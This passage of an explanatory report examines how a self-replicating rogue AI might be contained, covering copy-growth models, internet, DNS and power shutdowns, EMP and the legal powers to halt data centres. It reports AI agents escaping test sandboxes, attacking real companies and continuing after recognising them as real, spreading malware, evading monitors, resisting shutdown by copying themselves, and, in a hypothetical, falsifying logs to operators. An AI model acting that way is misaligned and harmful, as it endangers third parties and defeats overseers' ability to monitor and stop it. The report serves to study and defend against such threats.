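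Cutting the connections leaves the existing copies running, and each can still attack other machines on its local network. If the government restored the connections after a week without removing any of the 2,100 copies, there would be more than 14,000 within another six hours, provided there were enough machines. The cut has to last until engineers have found nearly all the copies, which takes far longer after 24 hours of copying than after six.

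#### When copies disappear

The calculation assumes that no copy is ever lost. In practice owners find them, machines restart and stolen accounts expire. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, add these losses using an equation from population biology:

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ)

Here *N* is the number of active agents and τ is the time one attempt takes. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and then adds κ new agents on average, while a fraction μ of the existing agents disappears. The population grows only if κ*q* is greater than μ. If each success adds one copy, as in the example above, defenders would have to remove more than 6 per cent of the copies every 54 minutes to shrink the slower population, and more than 33 per cent to shrink the faster one. If each copy lasted 10 days before the machine's owner found it, only about 0.4 per cent would be lost per hop, so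 ordinary detection would barely slow the growth in either case.

Crawley and Tanaka are more interested in agents that work together. If a group's chance of breaking into machines rises with its size *N*, there can be a critical size below which the group dies out and above which it grows, even though no single agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect, and it occurs in animals that survive better in groups.

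If this holds, an incomplete shutdown might still work. It could split the surviving copies into groups too small to sustain themselves, which ordinary losses would then eliminate. But this applies only if the agents need one another, and Palisade's replicas did not. Crawley and Tanaka describe their equations as a toy model not meant to make precise predictions. They also assume that the agents never run short of machines.

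### The incidents of 2026

Several AI models entered other organisations' systems in 2026, but the public accounts of these cases don't describe any lasting self-replication. All the cases began as tests of hacking ability.

The best-known case is the one OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), several OpenAI models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an isolated test environment and then reached Hugging Face's live systems. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, explains that the goal was to get the answers to the test. Crawley and Tanaka add that the agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's network, where they shared flaws they had found and coordinated their attacks.

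Crawley and Tanaka count this as a growing population because the agents recruited others that were already running. Recruiting a running agent is different from copying weights to a new machine. Recruited agents still run on OpenAI's servers, so the company could stop them by shutting down its own computers. Neither Crawley and Tanaka nor Anthropic mentions a copy that kept running anywhere else.

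Because of the OpenAI case, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents. It had told Claude that the tests were simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real.
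- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to go further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

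Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents. The malicious package did spread, but it was a small program that sent stolen data back and contained no model. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

These models were trying to finish a task and did not need extra copies. There is little evidence that models would copy themselves unprompted. Palisade reports that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests up to 2025, even as the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 per cent. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals deliberately using such agents. Once the copies had spread, a shutdown would face much the same problem whether a person or the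 AI itself had started the copying.

A model may also make copies because its job seems to require it. In a Shanghai AI Laboratory report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) told agents to keep an online service available while an automatic process kept shutting down running copies of it. Eighteen of the 21 model versions they tested started at least one new copy. Only seven ever set up a separate service that the process didn't target, which was more effective. The agents had permission to use the whole computer cluster, so this was not an escape, and the models dated from 2024 and 2025. Still, the result suggests that an agent with an ordinary instruction to stay online might respond to a partial shutdown by making more copies.

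The Anthropic cases also give some evidence about detection. The software library's security system removed the malicious package after about an hour. The earliest of the three break-ins took place in April, but when Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in late July, neither of the two it could reach had noticed.

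## Whether the global internet could be cut off

An AI that had copied itself to several countries would survive any one country's shutdown, so the next option is to cut off the internet everywhere. Vermeer examined whether the United States could do this alone and at short notice, in an extreme scenario where a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens the survival of the American government or humanity.

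In Gizmodo's *What would it take to shut down the entire internet?*, Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, compared the task to closing all the world's roads. Vermeer also found no central switch and looked instead for the places where control or traffic is most concentrated.

### Withdrawing the largest networks' routes

A few large companies, called Tier 1 providers, run the backbone of the internet. They carry one another's traffic for free, and together they can reach every other network. Vermeer thinks that if they all withdrew their BGP announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Egypt's providers cut off their own country this way in 2011.

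The American government would need control of nearly all these companies at the same time. No official list of them exists, though rankings of networks by number of customers give a good idea of which they are. Vermeer thinks most are probably based outside the United States. The companies would also have to carry out the order quickly, and their own monitoring systems would detect route changes on this scale and might automatically reverse or filter them.

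Even if all of that worked, the cutoff would still depend on the AI being unable to find another route. Many smaller networks connect directly to each other and exchange traffic without going through a Tier 1 provider. An AI with machines in several of these networks could pass data from one to the next. Vermeer considers it particularly unrealistic to assume that a very capable AI could not find such a route, though the route might be slow.

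In August 2020 a faulty instruction disabled much of the network of CenturyLink, an American Tier 1 provider, for about five hours. CenturyLink kept announcing routes it could no longer serve, so some customers who tried to switch to another provider still lost traffic. Cloudflare estimated that worldwide traffic fell by 3.5 per cent. One backbone company can therefore fail badly while most of the internet keeps working, and shutting down the internet would require nearly all of them to fail.

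The other accident, described in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, was a routing error that took Facebook offline in 2021. The outage lasted about six hours, partly because Facebook's engineers had lost remote access and had to go to the data centres in person. Operators who deliberately withdrew the world's routes could have the same trouble restoring them.

A government might be able to disrupt routing without controlling every big provider. A newer security system for BGP relies on a few central authorities, which could in principle invalidate many routes together, but few networks use it. *BGP Vortex* (Stöger, 2026) reported a weakness in common routing policies that could affect 96 per cent of networks. A government could not count on such a weakness, because network operators have a strong incentive to fix it once they know about it.

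The United States has direct power over internet providers on its own territory. Vermeer thinks forcing them to withdraw their routes might isolate the country from the rest of the world. This would be a national shutdown, and it would not stop copies of the AI already running on American machines.

### Disabling the domain name system

DNS looks more promising because fewer organisations control it. The root, a small file at the top of the system, lists where to find the directory for each ending, such as .com or .uk. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers, each of which is a group of identical machines in different places, with nearly 2,000 machines in total. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers this the more feasible option, though getting control of all 12 at once would still be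 extremely difficult.

Attackers tried to bring down the root servers in 2002 by flooding them with traffic. They knocked five of the 13 offline, but the system survived, according to Iowa State University (2025). A government might do better by ordering the operators to shut the servers down, but the orders would have to reach every copy of every server, including those in countries that objected.

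The effect would also be slow. Computers that look up names store the answers for a while, and many network administrators keep their own copy of the root file. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. In that time, one copy of an AI would become about 2,100 in the faster case of the growth calculation based on Palisade's experiment.

An AI that had stored numerical addresses would not need DNS. Each address takes four bytes in the older and still common format, so a list of a million would fill only four megabytes. The AI would have to save the list before the shutdown. Some entries would go out of date, especially those of home computers, but the AI's copies could send one another updates.

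A DNS shutdown would work best against a careless or hurried AI that had not saved any IP addresses. It could also stop simple malware the AI had left behind, if that malware looked up a domain name to receive commands, as Conficker did. But a government that knew the domain names could block them individually without disabling DNS for everyone.

### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

Withdrawing routes or disabling DNS leaves the physical network intact. Disconnecting the equipment would be more thorough, but there is too much of it. Vermeer cites counts of 1,000 to 1,500 internet exchange points, depending on the definition, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned in early 2025. A planned worldwide disconnection would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous agreement between governments. Vermeer thinks nobody could complete it in time to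 be useful against a rogue AI.

Traffic is much more concentrated than the number of sites suggests. A few exchange points, including those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, carry a disproportionate share of it. According to one estimate from 2016, 50 to 70 per cent of all internet traffic passed through the data centres of Loudoun County, which includes Ashburn. That figure is rough because nobody measures all the world's traffic. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic.

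If one route is disrupted, traffic can still arrive by another. Big internet companies have private links between their networks, and some own undersea cables, so a lot of their data never passes through a public exchange point. Satellite links would also still work. Vermeer expects that even disabling every exchange point in the world would slow traffic but not stop it.

### What happens when cables really break

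Undersea cables break often. ISPreview's *Cross-Party Inquiry Finds UK Unprepared for Attacks on Subsea Fibre Cables* (2025) puts the average at 150 to 200 faults a year. Most people never notice, because network operators have spare routes.

The best measurements of how cable failures affect internet traffic come from the Baltic Sea, where a cable between Sweden and Lithuania and another between Finland and Germany failed within about a day of each other in November 2024. In *Does the Internet Route Around Damage?*, Aben measured the effects with permanent test machines that contact one another every four minutes. About 20 per cent of the measured paths between Sweden and Lithuania became slower after the first break, as did about 30 per cent of those between Finland and Germany after the second. The delays were small, mostly under 20 milliseconds, and Aben found no sign that either break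 increased data loss.

West Africa was hit harder in March 2024, when an undersea landslide off Côte d'Ivoire damaged four cables at once. Several countries in the region lost most of their connectivity for hours. Hestina (2025) told a network engineers' conference that delays rose by 20 to 30 milliseconds and that more data was lost in transit. The added delay was small, but the lost data was a sign that the remaining routes were too full.

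Nobody knows how many cables a well-connected country could lose before the same thing happened there. Aben says this cannot be determined from the Baltic data. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy examined the problem for the United Kingdom in *Subsea telecommunications cables* (2025). According to *What if the internet went down?*, the committee considered immediate and complete disconnection implausible, but thought there could be a tipping point at which rerouting would fail because the remaining links had too little capacity. The country could then turn to satellites, but a member of the committee told Parliament that their capacity is significantly lower (Parallel Parliament, *Subsea Telecommunications Cables*).

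A government trying to cut off an AI would want to reach that tipping point but would have to guess where it was. If the government disconnected too few links, the internet would only slow down a little. Past the tipping point, some regions might lose almost all service while others kept working, and the AI could be in either kind of region.

### What a slow internet would stop

Gruetzemacher replies to Vermeer that a partial shutdown can still be useful. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* puts selective or broad network disruption at the middle of its three levels of response, below cutting power and industrial production. Gruetzemacher admits that the AI would probably still spread around the world, and does not estimate how much the disruption would slow it.

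An AI needs very different amounts of data for different jobs. The rough calculations in the table compare a fast server connection with one that has lost 99 per cent of its speed, and with the old telephone modems that some Egyptians used in 2011.

| What the AI sends | 1 gigabit a second | 10 megabits a second | 56 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page of instructions (3 kilobytes) | Instant | Instant | Under half a second |
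| A long request to a distant model (400 kilobytes) | Instant | A third of a second | About a minute |
| Weights of Qwen3.6-27B (54 gigabytes) | 7 minutes | 12 hours | About three months |
| Weights of one of the largest open models (1 terabyte) | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 4.5 years |

Slowing the internet would therefore interfere with copying far more than with coordination. In Palisade's chain, a hop took about 54 minutes on average. Suppose transferring the weights took seven of those minutes. If the connection lost 99 per cent of its speed, the same hop would take about 12.5 hours, allowing fewer than two hops a day instead of nearly 27. At a 33 per cent success rate, one copy would become about 1.7 on average after a day, compared with 2,100 on the fast connection.

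That makes a partial cut look nearly as good as a complete one for containing this kind of AI. But the calculation assumes that every link the AI uses is slow. Cutting undersea cables would leave connections inside a country at full speed, and machines in the same data centre could still copy weights to each other in minutes. The target machine might also have the weights already, if its owner uses the same open model. An agent like the worm Guan and colleagues tested, which installs only its software and relies on a model elsewhere for reasoning, could keep spreading over a very poor connection.

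Existing copies could also keep working together by exchanging plans and stolen passwords over almost any link. If a rogue AI had already reached its target machines, slowing the network would do little to stop it from acting.

The slow connection would also be of some use to the defenders, because engineers could still exchange messages and small software fixes. Sites that disconnected completely during the Morris worm could not do this. Most people would lose video and large downloads, but simple bank payments and emergency messages need very little data. A deliberate limit on speed could, in principle, preserve some of these services while making weights hard to move. After a sudden loss of cables, however, payments and video calls would compete for the same crowded links, and some programs would time out.

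Network operators could limit speeds more selectively, but they would have to prepare in advance and agree on what to protect. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing ways to divide national networks into separate parts, and agreeing with other governments beforehand on how to disconnect across borders. Some of these mechanisms would be automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. If their controls failed, they would leave the network disconnected, so an attacker could not keep it connected simply by breaking them. But a fault or a false alarm would also disconnect it.

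### Nuclear explosions in space

Vermeer's most drastic option is the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated in space. These explosions do little blast damage on the ground, but the pulse reaches a huge area. In 1962 the United States tested a weapon of about 1.4 megatons some 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The pulse knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, well over 1,000 kilometres away.

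The first part of the pulse, E1, lasts a tiny fraction of a second and creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. E2 resembles the effects of nearby lightning. E3 is slower and drives currents through long power lines, which can collapse the grid or damage its large transformers. Vermeer concentrates on E1 because it is the part most likely to break computers.

At its strongest, E1 reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. That could permanently damage many small components. If a metal building weakened the field tenfold, the same wire would receive 50 volts. Concrete and masonry also help, though less than metal, and many modern devices have some protection against static electricity. The effect on a particular computer would depend on details such as the direction of its wires and whether it was switched on.

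Longer cables pick up more energy from an electromagnetic pulse and can carry it into a shielded building. In a study of power plants, Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that wires can both pick up and conduct this energy, overloading simple motors and control electronics. Data centres use a lot of optical fibre, which doesn't conduct electricity, but they also need metal power cables. Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers* says that many operators have taken no protective measures against a pulse. Any protection their buildings offer is therefore mostly accidental, and an attacker would have trouble estimating it.

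#### The number of explosions

The weapon has to explode less than about 100 kilometres up for its pulse to reach full strength on the ground. The pulse would then cover more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would receive more than three quarters of the peak field. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States, an area of roughly eight million square kilometres, at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

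The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time, because each one disturbs the air that produces the pulse. Nobody knows how long the gaps would have to be. An AI that noticed the first explosion might use the gaps to move its work to machines elsewhere, if it still had a connection.

Hitting a known list of data centres might take fewer weapons. But a government that knew where they all were could try cutting their power instead, which Vermeer considers a better choice.

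Other countries might retaliate with nuclear weapons. A series of American warheads heading into space would look like the start of a nuclear war, and their effects would cripple other countries' infrastructure. The United States would have to convince its rivals very quickly that it was attacking an AI and not them. That would be difficult even with working communications, and a rogue AI might disrupt them or send false messages. Vermeer also notes that the pulse would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back, and concludes that it is extremely unlikely all the conditions could be met.

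### How much of the power grid would fail

The most detailed public study of an electromagnetic pulse's effects on the American grid comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which power companies help to fund. EPRI published the results in 2019 after a three-year project with 63 American utilities. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) explains that the researchers modelled a one-megaton weapon exploding 200 kilometres up. They also sent artificial pulses into protective relays, the devices that disconnect a power line when there is a fault.

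In the tests, the relays withstood the field itself better than expected, especially inside buildings with metal on all six sides. But surges arriving through their cables damaged them at lower voltages than expected, and the model predicted bigger surges than the researchers had anticipated. Metal walls would therefore protect a computer much better if its cables were protected too.

According to EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, a moderately strong electromagnetic pulse might damage or disrupt about 5 per cent of the transmission-line relays in one of America's large regional grids, and a stronger one about 15 per cent. EPRI thought a blackout across several states was possible but found no support for the idea that the whole country would lose power for years. It did not study power plants, local distribution lines or customers'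 equipment.

In the 2019 rebuttal *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid*, members of the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of experts from the military, government, universities and industry, argue that EPRI assumed a detonation well above the best height for E1 and considered only a single weapon. They also think EPRI underestimated how one failure leads to another, pointing out that a power line touching overgrown trees helped to start the 2003 blackout, which affected about 50 million people. Earlier government tests had found relays failing or malfunctioning at 3,000 to 5,000 volts, compared with 15,000 to 80,000 in EPRI's tests.

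The height of the explosion matters less for EPRI's 15 per cent figure, because that figure is already based on a field of 50,000 volts per metre, about the peak that Vermeer uses. The objection that EPRI left out most of the grid is harder to answer, and EPRI itself said that more research was needed there. Both groups also have reasons to be biased, since power companies would have to pay for expensive protection and the task force exists to warn about electromagnetic threats.

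Neither side studied an attack meant to disable an AI, and EPRI's results for one explosion can't simply be scaled up to 80. Still, if EPRI is roughly right about the equipment, much of the grid could recover, and undamaged computers would restart when power returned. If its critics are right, the blackout could last far longer, but an AI might still survive on shielded machines with their own generators or solar panels. A pulse could therefore do enormous damage without giving anyone much confidence that the AI was gone.

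### Sending other programs after the AI

The third option in Vermeer's paper would leave the infrastructure running. Engineers could release what Vermeer calls digital vermin, programs that spread as the rogue AI does and compete with it for computing power. They could also release a "hunter/killer" AI that looks for the rogue AI's copies and deletes them. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than a pulse or a global shutdown, but calls them highly speculative.

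AIs built to fight the rogue AI would have one advantage, since their makers could give them whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power. But they would need the freedom to break into other people's machines and adapt quickly, so people might lose control of them too. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he was even more sceptical about using one AI to keep another in check.

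Vermeer suggests releasing these tools first and then cutting the internet to limit the AI's spread. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly after containment, because they can't immediately take away the computers and connections an AI depends on. But a thorough shutdown would also stop a hunting program from spreading, so engineers would have to install it on each isolated network by hand, or keep some links open and risk letting the rogue AI use them.

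### The local measures Vermeer left out

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools probably can't deal reliably with a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide. He told Vox that in that situation "we have only bad options left to us." He thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction, but that smaller losses of control are likely enough to justify preparation.

Vermeer's conclusion covers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States could take alone, without time to negotiate. He excluded dividing up networks and cutting power to individual data centres. He also excluded physical attacks on power stations and computing sites, because they seemed hard to carry out on a global scale. He thinks that governments with plans already in place could combine local, regional and national responses, which would probably work better than a single drastic American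 one.

AI companies are already building controls much narrower than an internet shutdown. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had changed its emergency procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face. When a monitoring system reports dangerous behaviour, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The software company Salesforce sells a control that blocks agents' credentials to stop a single agent or a customer's whole account.

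Thirty minutes is less time than the average hop took in Palisade's experiment, so a pause that worked as intended could come before an AI had made its first copy elsewhere. The pause would still depend on the monitoring system detecting the problem, and OpenAI can pause only what runs on computers it controls.

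## Whether electricity to data centres could be cut in time, and who may order it

Vermeer's study left out the most obvious local measure, cutting the electricity to the data centre where a rogue AI is running. Barnett and colleagues say that shutting down an AI is relatively straightforward technically, as long as it is confined to data centres. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an AI by cutting its power, neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly.

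The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the first paper is about engineering and the second is mostly about authority. An electrician with the keys to the building might stop the machines in minutes, but a government official would first have to locate the building, identify a law that covers it, and get someone to act.

The white paper by Colgan and colleagues covers only American sites that run leading models for users. They also assume that the AI can't quickly re-establish itself elsewhere. They accept that cutting the power would probably fail if an AI could copy itself faster than officials could find it and issue an order. In Palisade's experiment, a copy took about 54 minutes on average, so officials might have only hours.

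### Six steps from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses in order of escalation, with cutting grid power last because it is the least precise and does the most harm.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
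| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks or cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Switch off the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
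| 5. Force others to disconnect its networks | Internet carriers, exchange points and the companies that rent out data centre space | There are many of them, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6. Cut grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Tests already suggest problems with the first two steps. In tests, AI agents have shown some ability to get round monitoring and have used credentials their operators didn't know about. Axios reports that Anthropic checked its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. Half were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the results don't show how often monitoring would miss ordinary misbehaviour.

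Cutting data centres off from the grid becomes relevant when the earlier steps fail, which Colgan and colleagues say could happen in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or may no longer be able to. The AI may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer. People may also take too long to agree that they have lost control.

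A capable AI could cause all four of these problems by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, or by feeding them false data so that nobody thinks anything is wrong. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the problems as independent. If they were, and each had a one in ten chance, all four would occur together in only one in 10,000 cases.

Responders could take several steps at once, such as preparing to disconnect the building while the developer was still cancelling passwords. This would save hours if cancelling the passwords didn't work. But if the alarm was false, the preparations might disrupt every other business in the building.

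### A rogue agent in rented space

Colgan and colleagues think officials might quickly set aside legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. They therefore concentrate on a less extreme case, in which a moderately dangerous AI is running at an identifiable location and its developer can't switch it off.

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading closed model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the resulting agent at a colocation data centre, a building where many companies rent space and power. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the original developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

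Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It starts extorting payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the defenders. Meanwhile, it gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

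By this point the first three steps have failed. The building's operator could still switch off the firm's machines, but it would be cutting off a paying customer whose records look normal. If the operator refused, the utility could disconnect the building, but every other tenant would lose grid power too. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, and that cutting grid power is at best a weak fallback.

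As in this example, AI agents have already broken into real companies and used stolen credentials, but there is no public record of one deceiving its own operator for weeks while doing so. The business arrangement is the most ordinary part of the example, and it is what leaves nobody clearly in charge of the off switch.

### Finding the machines

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, one of which is failure to locate the AI. Investigators couldn't limit the search to the biggest sites, because a model needs few chips to run.

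Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing an AI through its internet address. Watermarks in AI-written text, or software that recognises such text, might also help. If the AI is running on many personal computers instead of in a few data centres, they think finding it may be effectively impossible.

An internet address could also lead investigators to the wrong building. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the legal powers to halt AI systems, points out that an agent's control program and its model usually run on servers belonging to different companies. Investigators who traced an attack to the program's server might shut down that server but leave the model available to start another program elsewhere.

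Tracing an AI attack to its source can be slow even when the company running the agents has every reason to want them stopped. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, and 700 had joined the attack.

Better records of AI chips and data centres would give investigators a list of sites to search, though they wouldn't immediately know which site was running the AI. Barnett and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could track shipments of AI chips and inspect data centres with existing technology. Chips that securely report their own location were at a much earlier stage of development.

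### Batteries, diesel and gas

Even when officials know which building to cut off, disconnecting it from the grid probably won't stop the computers inside. Large data centres have batteries that take over immediately if the supply fails. These typically last only 5 to 15 minutes, because their main purpose is to keep the computers running until diesel generators start, which usually takes less than a minute.

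The generators can run for much longer. The Uptime Institute's widely used standard calls for at least 12 hours of fuel on site. Many operators store enough for one to three days and have contracts for further deliveries. At full load, a 100-megawatt data centre would burn roughly 640,000 litres of diesel a day, enough to fill about 20 road tankers. The authorities could therefore stop a big site within days by cutting its grid connection and blocking fuel deliveries.

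That calculation assumes the site keeps all its equipment running. A model that fits on about a dozen chips needs only about 20 kilowatts, plus cooling. If somebody switched off enough equipment to cut the site's power use to 1 per cent of normal, two days' fuel could in theory last 200 days. The real figure would be lower because big engines waste fuel at low load, but an operator who wanted to protect one customer's machines could probably keep them running for weeks.

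Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost the grid. *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* describes a well-documented case of this kind from July 2024, when 60 data centres in northern Virginia suddenly disconnected from the grid together and switched to their own generators. Standard safety equipment that protects computers from unstable voltage had reacted to a disturbance on the grid, without anyone ordering the disconnection.

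The sudden loss of about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid with a large surplus of electricity, and grid operators had to respond quickly. A government that disconnected dozens of data centres at once could cause the same problem. If it didn't warn the grid operator first, it might black out the surrounding area while the data centres kept running on their own power.

Backup equipment doesn't always work. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that rapid swings in the power used for AI computing cause batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out. A grid cut might therefore stop a site sooner than its fuel supply suggests. Relying on that would be reckless, though, because operators have a strong incentive to fix such faults.

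#### Data centres without a grid connection

Some new data centres will hardly depend on the grid. Connecting to it can take up to a decade, so developers are building their own gas plants. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that by October 2026 they had announced more than 100 off-grid gas plants at American data centres. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) gives a narrower count of 12 projects where on-site power would be the main supply, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Many of these plants haven't been built and some never will be, but step six of the ladder would be useless against a data centre that ran on one.

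An on-site gas plant can run for as long as its pipeline supplies fuel. Storing much gas at the site is difficult, so closing the pipeline would stop the turbines. Backup generators could then take over. A small off-grid data centre in Virginia ran on diesel when it lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026.

Many data centres have an emergency power-off control, meant for fires, that lets someone inside the building cut both the normal and the backup supply to a computer room. Police officers with a cooperative site engineer could probably shut down more in ten minutes than the utility could in a day. But the police would need legal authority to enter, and the engineer would want to know who would pay for the damage.

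### When a developer stops its own machines

A company that controls both the model and the computers can stop a rogue AI much more easily. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that a halt order stops a job's model output within 35 seconds. The company doesn't need a court order, and it can stop one job without turning off the electricity or disturbing other customers.

The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, but in July OpenAI took four days to learn that the attackers were its own agents. According to Axios, the company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, although it is easier to design an alarm for a past incident than for the next one. OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems, which would also remove the 30 minutes that staff now have to decide whether an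 alarm is false.

Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop everything it has set in motion. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent:

- the model itself
- its connections to outside tools
- the server running its control program
- the servers running the model
- the processors
- the power supply

Stopping the agent at any one of these six places leaves problems. If the model stops producing text, other computers may still carry out instructions it has already sent. If one tool is blocked, the agent may try another. A power cut can also corrupt the logs that investigators would need to find out what the agent did. Different companies often control these places, and Perez found no law that provides for halting several of them together.

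A developer also might not want to use its switch. Stopping a popular model loses money, and admitting that it is out of control could lead to lawsuits. Perez found that none of the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provides for halting a model already in operation. Their commitments are mostly about delaying development or release. OpenAI has clearly built a way to stop its jobs anyway, but that doesn't mean it has promised when it will use it.

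The US government got a developer to act quickly on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to do this, according to a news headline that Perez cites. Access returned in stages, and the public version was back worldwide on 1 July.

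| Who acts | What they do | Time to take effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stops a job on its own machines | 35 seconds after the order | Somebody noticing the problem |
| Anthropic, under government orders | Withdraws two models from users | Reportedly 90 minutes | A company willing to obey |
| A data centre operator, under a court order | Switches off a customer's machines | Probably hours to days | A judge, and the right address |
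| A utility | Disconnects a building from the grid | Often a day or more, until backup fuel runs out | Legal authority, and no new fuel deliveries |

The June order worked because Anthropic obeyed it, and because the government wanted to stop people from using the models. A developer can't withdraw an AI that is running on stolen or rented machines. A data centre company or a utility would have to cut the power, and the government would have to find a legal basis for ordering either of them to do it.

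### Older American emergency powers

No American law written for AI lets the government halt a system that is already running. A June 2026 executive order on advanced AI sets up only voluntary testing of models before release. Officials would therefore have to rely on laws written for other emergencies.

The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for "wire communication" after proclaiming a state or threat of war. The power to close radio stations also covers disasters and other national emergencies. No president has used this law to shut down internet service, and lawyers could dispute whether a rogue AI amounts to a threat of war. Even if courts accepted that it did, the order would cut the data centre's connections but leave its computers running.

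US electricity laws are mostly meant to maintain supply. A part of the Federal Power Act written for wartime lets the government order power plants to run and utilities to deliver electricity in an emergency. E&E News' *DOE plays out worst-case scenarios for US grid* describes the broad leeway this provision gives the president to keep coal and gas plants open. Using it to cut off one customer because of what its computers are doing would require a very broad reading of the law.

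A newer section of the same act covers attacks on the grid. If the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order measures to protect or restore the electricity system. A malicious electronic attack can qualify as such an emergency. The section might apply to an AI attacking power stations, but it would be much harder to use against one attacking hospitals, as the agent in the Brown example also does.

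In July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to switch from grid power to backup generators so that residents would have enough electricity for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The generators were meant to keep the computers running, which a shutdown order would need to prevent.

Texas comes closest to having a physical switch for cutting power to data centres. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, applies to very large electricity users, generally 75 megawatts or more, that connect to the grid after that year. Utilities must be able to cut power to these users when the grid is so short of electricity that ordinary customers face blackouts too. In a less severe shortage, the grid operator can have a site reduce its use or turn on its backup generators. Texas will therefore have the equipment to cut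 power to these sites, but the law lets officials use it only for electricity shortages.

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) summarises the white paper's view that the problem is mainly legal. Grid rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away.

Perez's research suggests that new laws wouldn't be enough. Two language models sorted about 1,400 reported cases of harm involving AI, of which Perez kept 1,213. In roughly 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. When the harm involved problems such as fraud or deepfakes, someone could often have intervened but lacked clear authority. For physical harm and autonomous systems, the technical means of stopping the system were usually missing. Most of these incidents were far smaller than one involving a rogue AI would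 be, and the sorting depended on the models' judgement. The findings still give some reason to build working switches while writing the rules for using them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

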